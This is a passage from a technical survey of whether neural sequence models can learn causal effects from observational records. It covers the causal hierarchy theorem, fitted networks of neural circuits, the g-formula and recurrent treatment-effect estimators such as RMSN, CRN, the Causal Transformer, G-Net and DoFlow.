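Any rule of the form xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + (0.9 − a)·yₜ fits this record perfectly, so the training procedure determines a. A linear model trained by gradient descent from zero weights will end up with a = 0.45, because identical inputs receive identical corrections. After the intervention it predicts 3.645, which is wrong under both rules. A model with a different architecture or starting weights might predict something else. Architecture therefore affects the answer, but nothing in the record favours one answer over another. More varied observational data would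 help here, whereas more printouts would not help with the coin machine. If small independent shocks hit x and y, the two series would diverge and one could tell from the log which of them x follows.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies finite, deterministic cases in which models give the same observed history but different results under intervention. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that such ambiguity is normal when scientists apply large models to many indirect measurements. Many incompatible mechanisms then give nearly the same relationships within the range of the data, so accurate prediction alone does not show that a model has found the right mechanism.

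Even experiments cannot resolve some ambiguities, such as the one between the two versions of the flood equation. For a simpler example, let U be a hidden fair coin and let X be 0 or 1, independently of U. In one system Y = U. In a second system Y = X xor U, which means that Y equals U when X is 0 and the opposite of U when X is 1. In both systems Y is a fair coin whatever X is, even when an experimenter sets X. But changing X would leave Y the same in every case in the first system and flip it in every case in the second. Suppose that in a past case X was 0 and Y was 1, so U must have been 1. Had X been 1, Y would still have been 1 in the first system but would have been 0 in the second.

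*WorldKernel* (2026) expresses the missing information as an entry in a matrix. The diagonal holds the probability of Y = 1 under each setting of X, which experiments reveal. The off-diagonal entry is the probability that the same case would have Y = 1 under both settings. Both systems have one half on the diagonal, but the off-diagonal entry is one half when Y = U and zero with xor. Given a case with X = 1 and Y = 1, the probability that Y would have been 0 without X is

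(½ − ½) / ½ = 0  for Y = U,  and  (½ − 0) / ½ = 1  for Y = X xor U

Experiments occasionally settle counterfactuals. If an experimenter finds that Y always matches the X they set, the coin machine must be copying X, so no noise could make a past case turn out differently. Bareinboim and colleagues use this copying system to illustrate the exception.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem generalizes these examples. Bareinboim and colleagues consider structural causal models that have no causal loops and finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values. They say a higher level "collapses" to a lower one for a given system if every model that agrees with the system at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher one. The theorem states that the levels almost never collapse.

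The result is even stronger for the step from observation to intervention, because that collapse never happens. The proof constructs a rival for every system. If some variables in the true system affect others, the rival has a single hidden variable that determines all the recorded ones, with probabilities chosen to reproduce the records. In the rival, no recorded variable affects any other, just as in the machine that prints the result of its hidden coin flip twice.

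If the true system contains no causal effects, the rival contains one that doesn't show up in the observational data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which X and Y look like two unrelated fair coins. The rival has two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂. X is 1 when the hidden coins match, and Y equals U₁, except that Y is also 1 when X is 1, U₁ is 0 and U₂ is 1. This exception never occurs without intervention, because X is 0 whenever the hidden coins differ. But if someone forces X to be 1, the exception applies a quarter of the time, and the probability that Y is 1 rises from one half to three quarters. A lack of correlation between X and Y therefore doesn't show that X has no effect on Y.

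The neural version follows because Xia and colleagues' neural causal models can represent the true system and its rivals equally well. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information is missing. For a worst-case family of systems with n variables, the gap between what observations and interventions reveal grows in proportion to n², even with infinite observational data, though this result doesn't describe a typical dataset. Chang (2026) argues in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that learning to predict the next entry provides no gradient signal that separates P(Y | X) from P(Y | do(X)). That is correct for a log like the reservoir's, but less clear for text that describes experiments.

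### What "measure zero" leaves open

In the theorem, "almost never" means with probability zero. A dart thrown at random at a square has zero probability of landing exactly on a line drawn across it, because the line has no area, even though it contains infinitely many points. Similarly, the systems for which the levels collapse have measure zero among all systems, so a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

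This is a statement about whole levels, not about each question. A level fails to collapse if even one of its questions remains open, though others may have definite answers. For example, we know that preventing tomorrow's flood won't change the position of the gates today.

Records can also limit the possible effects of an intervention without determining the exact effect. The reservoir's log covers 500 days with open gates, of which 140 ended in a flood. Opening the gates every evening would leave those days unchanged. The log doesn't show what open gates would have done on the other 500 days, so anywhere from 0 to 500 of them could have flooded. Over all 1,000 days, the flood rate under do(open) must therefore lie between 14% and 64%. The same reasoning gives a range of 12% to 62% for do(closed). The true rates, 20% for open gates and 40% for closed, lie within these ranges. The manager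 can reject a claim that open gates would cut flooding to 5%, but can't tell from the log which setting is better.

The theorem is also no argument against adding assumptions, because real systems aren't drawn at random and experimenters deliberately create special ones. When a coin toss decides who gets a treatment, for example, P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) are exactly equal. Medical trials rely on this equality, although a model drawn at random would satisfy it with probability zero.

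*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes the reverse argument, in which researchers defend an assumption because it excludes only a negligible, measure-zero set of models. In both arguments, the size of a set is a poor guide to whether the reservoir or patient at hand belongs to it. Judging that requires knowledge of how the data came about. Bareinboim and colleagues say that their theorem is not a general impossibility result, and that much of the field's best-known work identifies assumptions under which lower-level data are enough to answer higher-level questions. Forecasts of treatment effects from patient records rely on such assumptions.

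### What a causal graph adds

A causal graph is one way to state such assumptions. It has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and a separate mark for variables that may share a hidden cause, but no numbers. Xia and colleagues build the graph into a neural causal model by giving each variable's network only that variable's direct causes as inputs and letting networks share noise only where the graph allows a hidden common cause. They prove that a model restricted in this way can still represent the true system's answers to interventional questions. They also prove that such models can determine the answer to a question exactly when the graph and the observational distribution determine it.

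This leads to a practical test, which trains two copies of the model to reproduce the records while making one copy's answer to the causal question as low as possible and the other's as high as possible. If the answers match, the assumptions have settled the question. If they differ, the procedure reports failure. In the reservoir example, if the graph allows a hidden common cause of gates and floods, perfectly trained copies would return 14% and 64% for do(open). If the log included the storm forecast and the graph ruled out any other common cause, both would return 20%.

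A graph can be enough even when the forecast stays hidden. Suppose that the log records the operators' orders separately from the actual position of the gates, and that a faulty relay reverses one order in ten, whatever the weather. The flood risks from the original example then give these figures:

| Operators' order | Actual gate position | Flood risk |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 28% |
| Open | Closed | 56% |
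| Closed | Open | 12% |
| Closed | Closed | 24% |

Evenings with the same order have the same mix of good and bad forecasts, so the relay effectively assigns gate positions at random among them. Operators give each order half the time, so averaging over the two orders gives flood rates of (28 + 12)/2 = 20% with the gates open and (56 + 24)/2 = 40% with them closed, which are the correct interventional rates. An order to open leads to open gates nine times in ten, so the flood rate under that order would be 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 22%, compared with 38% under an order to close. Causal researchers call this the front-door pattern. A hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome, but the action affects the outcome only through a recorded step that the hidden cause doesn't directly affect.

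The calculation depends on the claim that the weather has no influence on the relay. If storms caused the fault, the figures could be badly wrong even with a good fit to the log, so the claim has to come from someone who knows the relay.

Xia and colleagues tried their procedure on eight simulated systems, including a front-door one. In the four systems where the graph and the data determine the effect, the gap between the two copies gradually shrank towards zero. In the other four, it grew quickly and stayed wide. They also trained a generative model without a graph and took its P(y | x) as the effect of x. With more data, this model fit the records better, but it got the effect wrong in every system except one where P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) are equal. The systems were small and the graphs were correct by construction, so the experiment shows that a correct graph helps but doesn't test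 any way of finding one.

### Networks fitted to neural recordings

Neuroscientists train recurrent networks to reproduce the recorded activity of neurons, then study the fitted network as a model of the circuit. They can check the model by silencing or stimulating some of the neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) notes that many parameter settings remain consistent with the observed activity even after extensive recording. A model of motor cortex in *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fitted the data about equally well with no recurrent connections, with strong ones, and with many settings in between.

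Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, studied methods that use neural activity to infer which neurons connect to which. According to Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020), the results are biased however much data one collects, even with access to every neuron. Neurons in such networks are highly correlated, and the methods tend to find connections that don't exist. An earlier Fiete Lab post, *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020), attributes the bias to a mismatch between the real dynamics and the statistical model. The errors in these fully observed circuits therefore come from the wrong model, not hidden neurons, which is evidence against blaming the data alone.

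The proposed remedy is to collect different data by suppressing the circuit with a simple input and recording its activity far from its usual equilibrium. With enough of these data, Das and Fiete expect that even a simple correlational method could do much better than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary recordings (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2020).

Recording only some of a circuit's neurons can also lead a model to the wrong mechanism. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, simulated two circuits that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, in which activity sustains itself along one direction. The other was a feedforward chain, which preserves a memory by passing activity from one stage to the next. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a model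 with five hidden dimensions. The fits were excellent, but both models looked like line attractors, even though the real chain had no direction in which activity decayed slowly. Both models scored above 6 on a measure that compares the two longest time constants and counts anything above 1 as an approximate line attractor. A score of 6 means that the longest time constant is 64 times the next.

A circuit of two neurons shows how this happens. Neuron 1 drives neuron 2 with weight b, neither neuron excites itself, both decay with a time constant of 1, and equal, independent noise hits each. A researcher records only neuron 2, for a very long time, and fits a linear model in which it can excite itself. Qian and colleagues' formula for the fitted weights then gives a self-excitation of

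b² / (b² + 2)

which is 2/3 when b = 2, although the true value is 0. The hidden neuron's input lasts for a while, and the model attributes this persistence to neuron 2. It therefore predicts that a pulse delivered directly to neuron 2 will fade with a time constant of 3 when the real one is 1. Neuron 1 is a hidden common cause of neuron 2's activity at successive moments.

In Qian and colleagues' linear setting, recording every neuron recovers the true weights exactly with unlimited data, because the fitted model has the right form and the noise pushes the circuit in all directions. Recording only some of the neurons isn't always misleading, since it doesn't produce spurious attractors when the circuit's connections are symmetric.

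Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, directly tested whether fitted networks could predict the effects of interventions. They simulated two circuits, each with an area A and an area B of 250 neurons. Only one circuit had connections from B back to A, but the two behaved almost identically without intervention. The researchers fitted recurrent networks only to trials without interventions, then activated or silenced area B and compared the response of area A with that of the simulated circuit.

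They compared a generic recurrent network with one that had biological constraints. In the constrained network, neurons fire in discrete spikes, each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all (Dale's law), inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area, and connections between areas are sparse. The table gives the distance between the fitted network's activity and the circuit's, so lower is better.

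| Network | Feedforward circuit, undisturbed | Feedforward circuit, perturbed | Recurrent circuit, undisturbed | Recurrent circuit, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Constrained | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Constrained, without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Constrained, without local inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |

The generic network matched undisturbed trials slightly better than the constrained network did, but it matched perturbed trials far worse. When the researchers silenced area B, area A became active on every trial in the generic network. In the real circuits, the share of trials with an active area A stayed the same or fell by 3 percentage points. Across all perturbations, the error in that share averaged 48.5 percentage points for the generic network and 7 for the constrained one. Some of the individual estimates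 are very uncertain, but Sourmpis and colleagues found the same reversal in ranking in recordings from mice.

Both networks are recurrent and have the same number of neurons, and both were trained on the same data for the same number of steps, so recurrence can't explain the failure. The improvement came from biological knowledge that was built into the architecture, not learned from the recordings. This supports Pearl's view that causal answers need outside assumptions, but it also means the contrast between data and architecture is too simple. Two designs can fit the same data equally well and still differ greatly in their causal predictions because one contains better assumptions.

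*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a similar result in a simulated zebrafish. An unconstrained model largely missed the influence of one group of neurons on another and relied on spurious recurrent activity. A second model received a map that functioned much like a causal graph, showing which neurons in the first group could connect to which in the second, but not how strongly. This model recovered the signs of the connections and the pattern of their strengths.

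Fitted networks sometimes pass such tests. In *CORNN* (2023), a recurrent network was trained on a subsample of neurons from a simulated circuit whose equations and time scales differed from its own. It still reproduced the observed neurons' response to a new disturbance. *CORNN* also cautions against reading the network's weights as synapses, since they describe how activity in one neuron relates to activity in another. A model can thus predict some interventions correctly with the wrong wiring, so success on one perturbation is weak evidence of success on others.

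### The kernel obstruction theorem

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) appears to show that language models face a further barrier. It considers a test called Corr2Cause. For each item, the model reads a description of which variables correlate and which are independent given others, and has to work out whether a causal claim follows, rather than forecast a sequence of events.

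The theorem concerns models that score a possible answer by the rule

s(z) = ⟨w, φ(z)⟩

where z is the question together with the answer, φ(z) is a fixed list of features, and w is a list of learned weights whose overall size is at most B. Suppose that a right and a wrong answer have nearly identical features, with a similarity of at least 1 − δ. Their scores can then differ by at most Bκ√(2δ), where κ is the maximum size of a feature list. If the features barely register the difference, only very large weights could turn it into a clear preference.

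Roy and Parbhoo estimate that δ shrinks in proportion to 1/d² for problems with d variables, because the description gets longer while the decisive part stays short. The largest possible difference in score then shrinks in proportion to 1/d, so going from 6 variables to 24 cuts it to a quarter.

The theorem requires the features to stay fixed. This is approximately true of very wide networks in the lazy regime, where training changes the weights so little that the network behaves like a weighted sum of its initial features. Roy and Parbhoo apply the theorem to fine-tuning, preference training and learning from examples in the prompt, but only by treating each as a predictor with fixed features. They say in their summary that escaping the obstruction means leaving the lazy regime. A network that learns new features during training can make the two answers differ, and the theorem places no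 limit on it. In the abstract, they describe the failure as fundamental to these training methods, which goes well beyond what they prove. The proof also requires the two feature lists to be the same size, a condition missing from the theorem's statement.

The paper's main illustration has a different flaw. It compares a chain, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, with a fork, V₁ ← V₂ → V₃. These graphs imply the same independences, so no method could distinguish them from the independences alone. The paper says instead that a model fails to separate them because their descriptions are so similar.

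The experiments give the theorem only limited support. A fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a fairly small language model, scored 92.0 out of 100 on the original test, which has up to six variables. Roy and Parbhoo's alternative scored 93.2 with its best model. On a new test with 21 to 24 variables, a fine-tuned network was right 35.1% of the time and the alternative 79.8%. But every correct answer in the new test is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%. The low score shows that the fine-tuned network answered "yes" too often, which could have causes other than the obstruction.

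The alternative method asks an unmodified language model small questions, such as whether V₃ would change under do(V₁), and a separate program uses the answers to update the probabilities of candidate graphs. Roy and Parbhoo call these queries interventions, but they don't change anything in the world. Their guarantee assumes that the model answers correctly more than half the time. If the variables are labeled only with letters, the model can use only the listed correlations, which don't determine the answer for the chain and the fork.

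The kernel theorem, even where it holds, describes a weakness of a training regime. The network can fail even when the description of the statistics determines the answer, and a network that learned better features might succeed. But no improvement in features would let a network determine whether the coin machine copies X or prints a hidden coin twice, because both mechanisms produce the same printouts.

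## The argument that recurrent networks suffice when confounders are recorded

Researchers who estimate treatment effects from medical records accept that they can't answer causal questions from a log of past decisions alone. They add assumptions about how doctors made those decisions, and argue that a recurrent network can then learn to estimate those effects from observational data. The argument applies when the records include the confounders, which are common causes of a treatment and an outcome, such as the storm forecast that affected both the gates and the floods.

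Even when confounders are recorded, an ordinary forecast can mislead. Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, discuss a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia so that a hospital could send low-risk patients home. The model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die because doctors sent them straight to intensive care, where they received more aggressive treatment. The forecast was right as long as this practice continued, but a hospital that relied on it to send asthmatics home would have put them in danger. Schulam and Saria conclude that a model for decisions should predict outcomes under a stated action, whatever doctors did in the past.

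### Three assumptions

Let Hₜ stand for everything on record before the treatment decision at step t, including earlier treatments and test results. Aₜ is the treatment that the patient actually gets at that step, and Yᵃ is the outcome that the patient would have under a plan a. The distribution of Yᵃ is therefore P(y | do(a)). The three assumptions are:

- **Consistency**: if a patient in fact received plan a, then Y = Yᵃ.
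- **Support**: P(Aₜ = aₜ | Hₜ) > 0 for every history Hₜ that can occur.
- **No hidden common cause**: Yᵃ ⊥ Aₜ | Hₜ at every step, where ⊥ means "is independent of".

Consistency requires that the plan describe one definite treatment. It fails if "chemotherapy" covers several doses with different effects, much as "no flood" covered several ways of keeping the river out. Support requires that some patients with each kind of history received the planned treatment. *G-Net* (Li, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model could do without support if it extrapolated correctly to patients it has never seen, but the forecasters in *WhatIf-Bench* extrapolated badly.

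The last assumption is that if two patients have the same chart, the treatment the doctor chooses for each reveals nothing more about how either would fare under a given treatment. This allows some hidden causes. A patient's general frailty, for example, may affect both test results and survival without biasing the estimates, provided that doctors respond only to the recorded results.

### Robins's formula for two steps

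In 1986 the epidemiologist James Robins proposed a method for cases in which treatments and confounders influence each other over time. A hypothetical example with two treatment decisions shows how the method's central equation, the g-formula, works.

Doctors first decide by coin toss whether to treat a patient early. They then examine the patient's state L, which is bad with probability 0.8 without early treatment and 0.4 with it. If L is bad they give late treatment with probability 0.9, and if L is good with probability 0.1. The final risk of a bad outcome is 0.5 with late treatment and 0.7 without it when L is bad, and 0.1 and 0.2 when L is good. For 1,000 patients treated early, the expected counts are these:

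| State L | Late treatment | Patients | Bad outcomes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Yes | 360 | 180 | 50% |
| Bad | No | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Good | Yes | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Good | No | 540 | 108 | 20% |

Late treatment helps in both states. Yet 186 (44%) of the 420 patients who received it had a bad outcome, compared with 136 (23%) of the 580 who did not receive it.

The g-formula recovers the true risks from the same table. Let a = (a₁, a₂) be a plan for the early and the late treatment. The derivation starts from P(Yᵃ = y) and takes four steps:

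1. Early treatment shares no hidden cause with the outcome, so P(Yᵃ = y) = P(Yᵃ = y | a₁).
2. Splitting the patients by their state gives Σₗ P(Yᵃ = y | a₁, l) P(l | a₁).
3. Among patients with the same early treatment and state, late treatment shares no hidden cause with the outcome, so this equals Σₗ P(Yᵃ = y | a₁, l, a₂) P(l | a₁).
4. These patients did receive the plan, so by consistency Yᵃ is their observed outcome, and the result is Σₗ P(y | a₁, l, a₂) P(l | a₁).

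Support guarantees that each group in the sum contains some patients. The final expression has no do-operator, so we can calculate it from the records. It gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26 for early and late treatment, and 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40 for early treatment alone.

As with the sluice gates, the misleading figures come from the wrong weights, here P(l | a₁, a₂) instead of P(l | a₁). Among patients treated early, 40% are in the bad state, but among those who also got late treatment the share is 86%. The same calculations for all four plans give:

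| Plan | Risk in the records | Risk if everyone followed the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early and late treatment | 44% | 26% |
| Early treatment only | 23% | 40% |
| Late treatment only | 49% | 42% |
| No treatment | 35% | 60% |

Comparing only patients in the same state works for the late treatment, because L comes before it, but hides the whole benefit of the early treatment, which works by improving L. Among patients in the bad state who get late treatment, the risk is 50% whether or not they had early treatment, even though early treatment lowers the risk by 16 points with late treatment and by 20 points without it.

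Comparing patients within the same state can also make early treatment look harmful. If frailty affects both L and survival, patients who are in the bad state despite early treatment will tend to be frailer than those who are there without it, and their survival will tend to be worse for that reason.

A recurrent network trained to predict every next entry in these charts learns both P(l | a₁) and P(y | a₁, l, a₂), which is all the g-formula requires, but the answer depends on how someone uses the network. If a program enters the early treatment, samples a state from the network, enters the late treatment and reads the predicted risk, the average over many runs approaches 26%. A network trained to predict the outcome from the two treatments alone gives 44%.

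When only one treatment decision remains, a plain network needs no correction, given enough data. Li and Shahn's team note that the g-formula then reduces to the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the history and the treatment. Forecasting outcomes under a plan with several steps is harder, because patients' future states depend on earlier treatments and would normally influence later ones.

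### Four methods

G-Net carries out the g-formula by simulation. A recurrent network learns to predict each recorded variable from the patient's history. To forecast the outcome of a treatment plan, a program sets the first treatment, draws the patient's next state from the network's predictions, and repeats these steps until the plan ends. It runs this simulation many times and averages the outcomes. The network predicts expected values, so the program adds to each prediction an error drawn at random from those the network made on patients it was not trained on. This assumes that errors have the same distribution whatever the patient's history.

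Because G-Net produces a state at every step, it can evaluate plans that depend on that state. In the example, the plan "treat early, then treat late only if L is bad" has a risk of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. But the network has to predict every confounder well. An intensive-care chart may contain dozens of measurements, and errors at one step carry into the next.

*Forecasting Treatment Responses Over Time Using Recurrent Marginal Structural Networks* (Lim, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2018) avoided this by weighting the patients. In the example, 40 patients in the bad state went without late treatment. Each had a one-in-ten chance of going without it, so each counts ten times, which makes 400. The 360 who got it had a nine-in-ten chance, so each counts 1/0.9 times, which also makes 400. The same procedure gives 600 patients in the good state in each group, treated late and not. The two groups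 now have the same mix of states, and their risks are 26% and 40%.

The recurrent marginal structural network (RMSN) uses LSTMs to estimate these probabilities of treatment from the history. Another LSTM, trained on the weighted records, summarises the chart, and a final one forecasts the outcome from that summary and the planned treatments, without having to predict the other measurements. But the weights multiply over time, so a patient whose doctors made a one-in-ten choice five times in a row would count 100,000 times. Lim and colleagues reduce the weights of treatments that are rare in general and cap the most extreme weights, which makes the estimates steadier but adds some bias.

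*Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time Through Adversarially Balanced Representations* (Bica, Jordon and colleagues, 2020) introduces the counterfactual recurrent network (CRN), which does not use weights. The CRN turns a patient's history into a list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it to two other networks. One predicts the outcome, and the other predicts which treatment the doctor chose. Training changes the representation so that the first network predicts well and the second predicts badly, with a factor λ setting how much the second goal counts. The aim is a "balanced" representation, in which patients look alike whatever treatment they received.

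*Causal Transformer for Estimating Counterfactual Outcomes* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2022) has the same aim but replaces the LSTM with three linked transformers, one each for treatments, outcomes and other measurements. To balance the representation, the paper trains it so that the guessing network gives every treatment the same probability.

All four methods divide time into equal steps, but real charts have measurements at irregular times. Schulam and Saria use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves that narrows as measurements come in. They fit it together with a model of when events happen and a model of which actions doctors choose, so that doctors' habits don't distort the curves. Their method also assumes that doctors' decisions about when to act don't depend on unrecorded signs of the patient's future, and that the times of measurement carry no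 hidden information about the values. The second assumption fails if patients come in for tests only when they feel worse and nobody records how they feel. The chart would then exaggerate their decline.

### Tumours and intensive care

Lim and colleagues tested their method on a simulator of lung cancer, which later papers also used. The volume V of a tumour changes from day to day according to

V(t) = (1 + ρ log(K / V(t−1)) − β_c C(t) − α d(t) − β d(t)² + eₜ) · V(t−1)

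where C is the concentration of a chemotherapy drug, d is the dose of radiation, e is noise, and the other letters are constants that differ between patients. Doctors in the simulation are more likely to give either treatment when the tumour has been large over the past 15 days. A parameter γ sets how strongly they respond to size. At γ = 0 they toss a coin. At γ = 10 the probability of treatment runs from under 1% for the smallest tumours to over 99% for the largest.

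They trained RMSN on 10,000 simulated patients with γ = 10 and tested it on patients whose treatment did not depend on tumour size. Five days ahead, its error was 1.14% of the largest possible tumour volume, compared with 5.84% for a linear model that also used weights. The linear model's error fell to 4.09% when the test patients were treated like those in the training data, which suggests that it had partly learned how the doctors assigned treatment.

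Bica and colleagues compared forecasts with simulated outcomes under treatments the patients did not get. With γ = 5, the five-step error was 3.18% for CRN, 4.37% for RMSN and 7.95% for the linear model. When they used the forecasts to choose treatments three steps ahead, CRN picked the better treatment for 83% of patients and RMSN for 75%. The difference was larger for timing. In a version where only radiotherapy depended on tumour size, at a horizon of seven steps, CRN found the best day for treatment in 64% of cases and RMSN in 26%.

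Melnychuk and colleagues then used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays. In one test, they combined real patients' measurements with simulated outcomes so that the true effects were known. In the other, they predicted patients' actual diastolic blood pressure. The table gives root mean square errors, which are on different scales in the two tests.

| Method | Simulated outcome, 1 step | Simulated outcome, 5 steps | Simulated outcome, 10 steps | Blood pressure, 1 step | Blood pressure, 5 steps |
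|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with weights | 0.37 | 1.14 | over 10 | 6.37 | 14.44 |
| RMSN | 0.24 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 5.20 | 11.64 |
| CRN | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 4.84 | 10.40 |
| G-Net | 0.34 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 5.13 | 14.08 |
| Causal Transformer | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 4.59 | 10.14 |

The Causal Transformer has the lowest error throughout, though this alone doesn't show that attention is better than recurrence at causal tasks. G-Net follows the g-formula most directly, yet it is the weakest of the neural methods over longer horizons. The formula guarantees that a method is estimating the right quantity, but the estimate may still be poor if the network has to simulate many intermediate measurements. The blood pressure results measure how well each method predicts patients' blood pressure under the treatments their doctors chose. They provide little evidence of causal accuracy, because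 nobody knows what the pressure would have been under other treatments.

### Does balancing remove the bias?

The two-step example shows that balance does not always remove the bias from confounders, although Bica and colleagues argue that it does, and Melnychuk and colleagues say the same of their version. Among patients treated early, 86% of those who got late treatment were in the bad state, compared with 7% of those who did not. Any information about the state would help the guessing network, so a perfectly balanced representation cannot contain any. The outcome network can then use only the treatments, and its best predictions are 44% with late treatment and 23% without, the same misleading figures as before. An unbalanced network that is given the state would predict the effect of late treatment correctly.

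To support their claim, Bica and colleagues cite a result by Robins that estimates are unbiased when the history does not predict treatment. This holds in a randomised trial, and in records after weighting, because the treated and untreated groups then have the same mix of patients. But removing the state from a network's memory doesn't change which patients the doctors treated. Both papers also prove that the training objective is at its best when the representation is balanced, though not that a balanced representation gives the right effects.

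In practice, neither method enforces perfect balance. The Causal Transformer gives the balancing term a weight of only 0.01. Mild balancing might still help when data are limited, by making a network less likely to rely too heavily on patterns in who gets treated. Bica and colleagues found that at γ = 10, CRN's one-step error was 48.1% lower than that of the same network without balancing (λ = 0).

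Later results, however, indicate that balancing explains very little of the Causal Transformer's lead over CRN. When Melnychuk and colleagues removed balancing, the model's errors on simulated tumours, which ranged from 0.63 to 1.32, changed by between −0.02 and +0.07. On the intensive-care data with simulated outcomes, the ten-step error rose only from 0.59 to 0.61.

Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series*, trained CRN and the Causal Transformer with and without balancing. On simulated tumours, balancing made little difference when γ was 1 or 3. At γ = 10, where confounding was strongest and balancing should matter most, the unbalanced versions did better in most cases, and the results of the balanced ones varied much more from run to run. Balancing didn't help on the intensive-care data either. These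 results don't prove that balancing causes bias. G-Net, RMSN and the linear model did poorly when confounding was weak but held up better when it was strong. *DeepBlip* (2025), which presents a more recent method for estimating effects over time, describes CRN's approach to confounding as heuristic.

This mostly supports the argument that recurrent networks suffice. If the confounders are recorded, an ordinary network with the right inputs and a proper simulation or weighting scheme has a better theoretical basis than one trained to discard information about them.

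### Sequence models with a causal graph

*Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026) still included RMSN, CRN and the Causal Transformer among its baselines. Other recent systems start from a full causal graph, which lets a user intervene on variables other than a designated treatment.

DoFlow, Wu and colleagues' system that lets a user overwrite any variable, gives each variable in the graph its own recurrent network and its own flow. The network summarises the past of the variable and its parents. The flow is a reversible function that uses this summary to turn a random draw from a bell curve into the variable's next value. To forecast the effects of a plan, a program goes through the variables in causal order at each time step, inserting the planned values and drawing the rest. This is essentially G-Net's simulation, with the graph determining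 each network's inputs.

Wu and colleagues compared DoFlow with a GRU on simulated systems with a tree-shaped graph and additive noise. They gave the GRU the same graph by training a separate network for each variable on its own past and its parents' past. Without an intervention, the GRU's error was 0.65, close to DoFlow's 0.57. With an intervention, the GRU's error rose to 1.01, while DoFlow's was 0.54. The GRU therefore forecast poorly under intervention even though it had the correct graph and forecast well without one.

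Because the flow is reversible, DoFlow can also estimate counterfactuals for past cases. It runs the flow backwards to infer the noise behind an observed value, then forwards with the changed history. In the same systems, its error on these counterfactuals was only 0.11, because reusing the noise removes most of the uncertainty. Wu and colleagues prove that the method finds the true counterfactual if the noise is independent of the past, each value always rises or always falls with the noise, and the flow fits perfectly. The second condition selects between systems that can't be distinguished using any data, like the two rivers.

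DoFlow also did well on data from a hydropower plant. Wu and colleagues took 12 real outages, treated the breakdown of the turbine signals as an intervention and forecast the rest of the system. DoFlow's error was 1.21, compared with 2.08 for the best of six other forecasters. But nobody deliberately changed the turbine signals. If one fault disturbed both the turbine and the generator, that common cause could explain why the forecast was accurate.

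On the tumour simulator, the reported five-step error is 2.08% for DoFlow and 3.18% for CRN. Some of the figures for other methods come from Bica and colleagues, who divided errors by the largest possible tumour volume, whereas the formula for DoFlow divides by the average volume. A given percentage therefore represents a smaller absolute error for DoFlow than for those methods, so its lead may be larger than it looks, but a fair comparison would need one scale for all methods.

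Im, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use an even simpler method in *Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines*. They write each case as a sequence in causal order and train a transformer to predict the next entry. If the reservoir's log included the storm forecast, the sequence for each evening would be forecast, gates, flood. To calculate the effect of do(open), a program has the model generate many forecasts, adds "open" after each one and averages the predicted flood risks, which gives 20%. The same model can answer several causal questions without retraining.

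One of their tests used a small maze with hidden obstacles. The model had to predict a walker's distance from the exit after six planned moves, averaged over starting positions. It did about as well as a reinforcement learning program that knew the walker's position after every move. The model could also predict the result of fixing only the first four moves, by averaging over how walkers in the data usually continued. The reinforcement learning program failed at this because it had learned the best continuation instead of the usual one.

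Another test used real abstracts of computer science papers with simulated acceptance decisions to measure how much the word "theorem" raised a paper's chances. Fashionable titles were a confounder. When their influence was strong, the true effect was 2.8 percentage points. A raw comparison gave 16.0, and a fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, gave 2.5. When their influence was weak, the true effect was 6.2 points, and the raw comparison (6.5) was closer to it than GPT-2 (4.1). The same network trained from scratch estimated almost no effect at any level of confounding, so the method depended on what GPT-2 had already learned about language.

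Im and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, that someone must know the full causal graph and observe every variable in it. Wu and colleagues make the same assumption. Neither approach requires a particular kind of network, because the g-formula needs only accurate conditional predictions. Both could use state-space models, which carry a state of fixed size like a recurrent network but update it by a simpler rule.

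### What the tests leave out

All the tests above with known treatment effects use simulated outcomes. In the tumour simulator, doctors respond to the recorded size of the tumour and to nothing else that affects the outcome, so there is no hidden common cause. Tumour volume is both the outcome and the only confounder that changes over time, whereas doctors in a real hospital respond to many signs besides the outcome. A network that predicts the volume step by step, taking each prediction as input to the next step, is already close to the g-formula, which may be one reason why unbalanced networks do well in the simulator.

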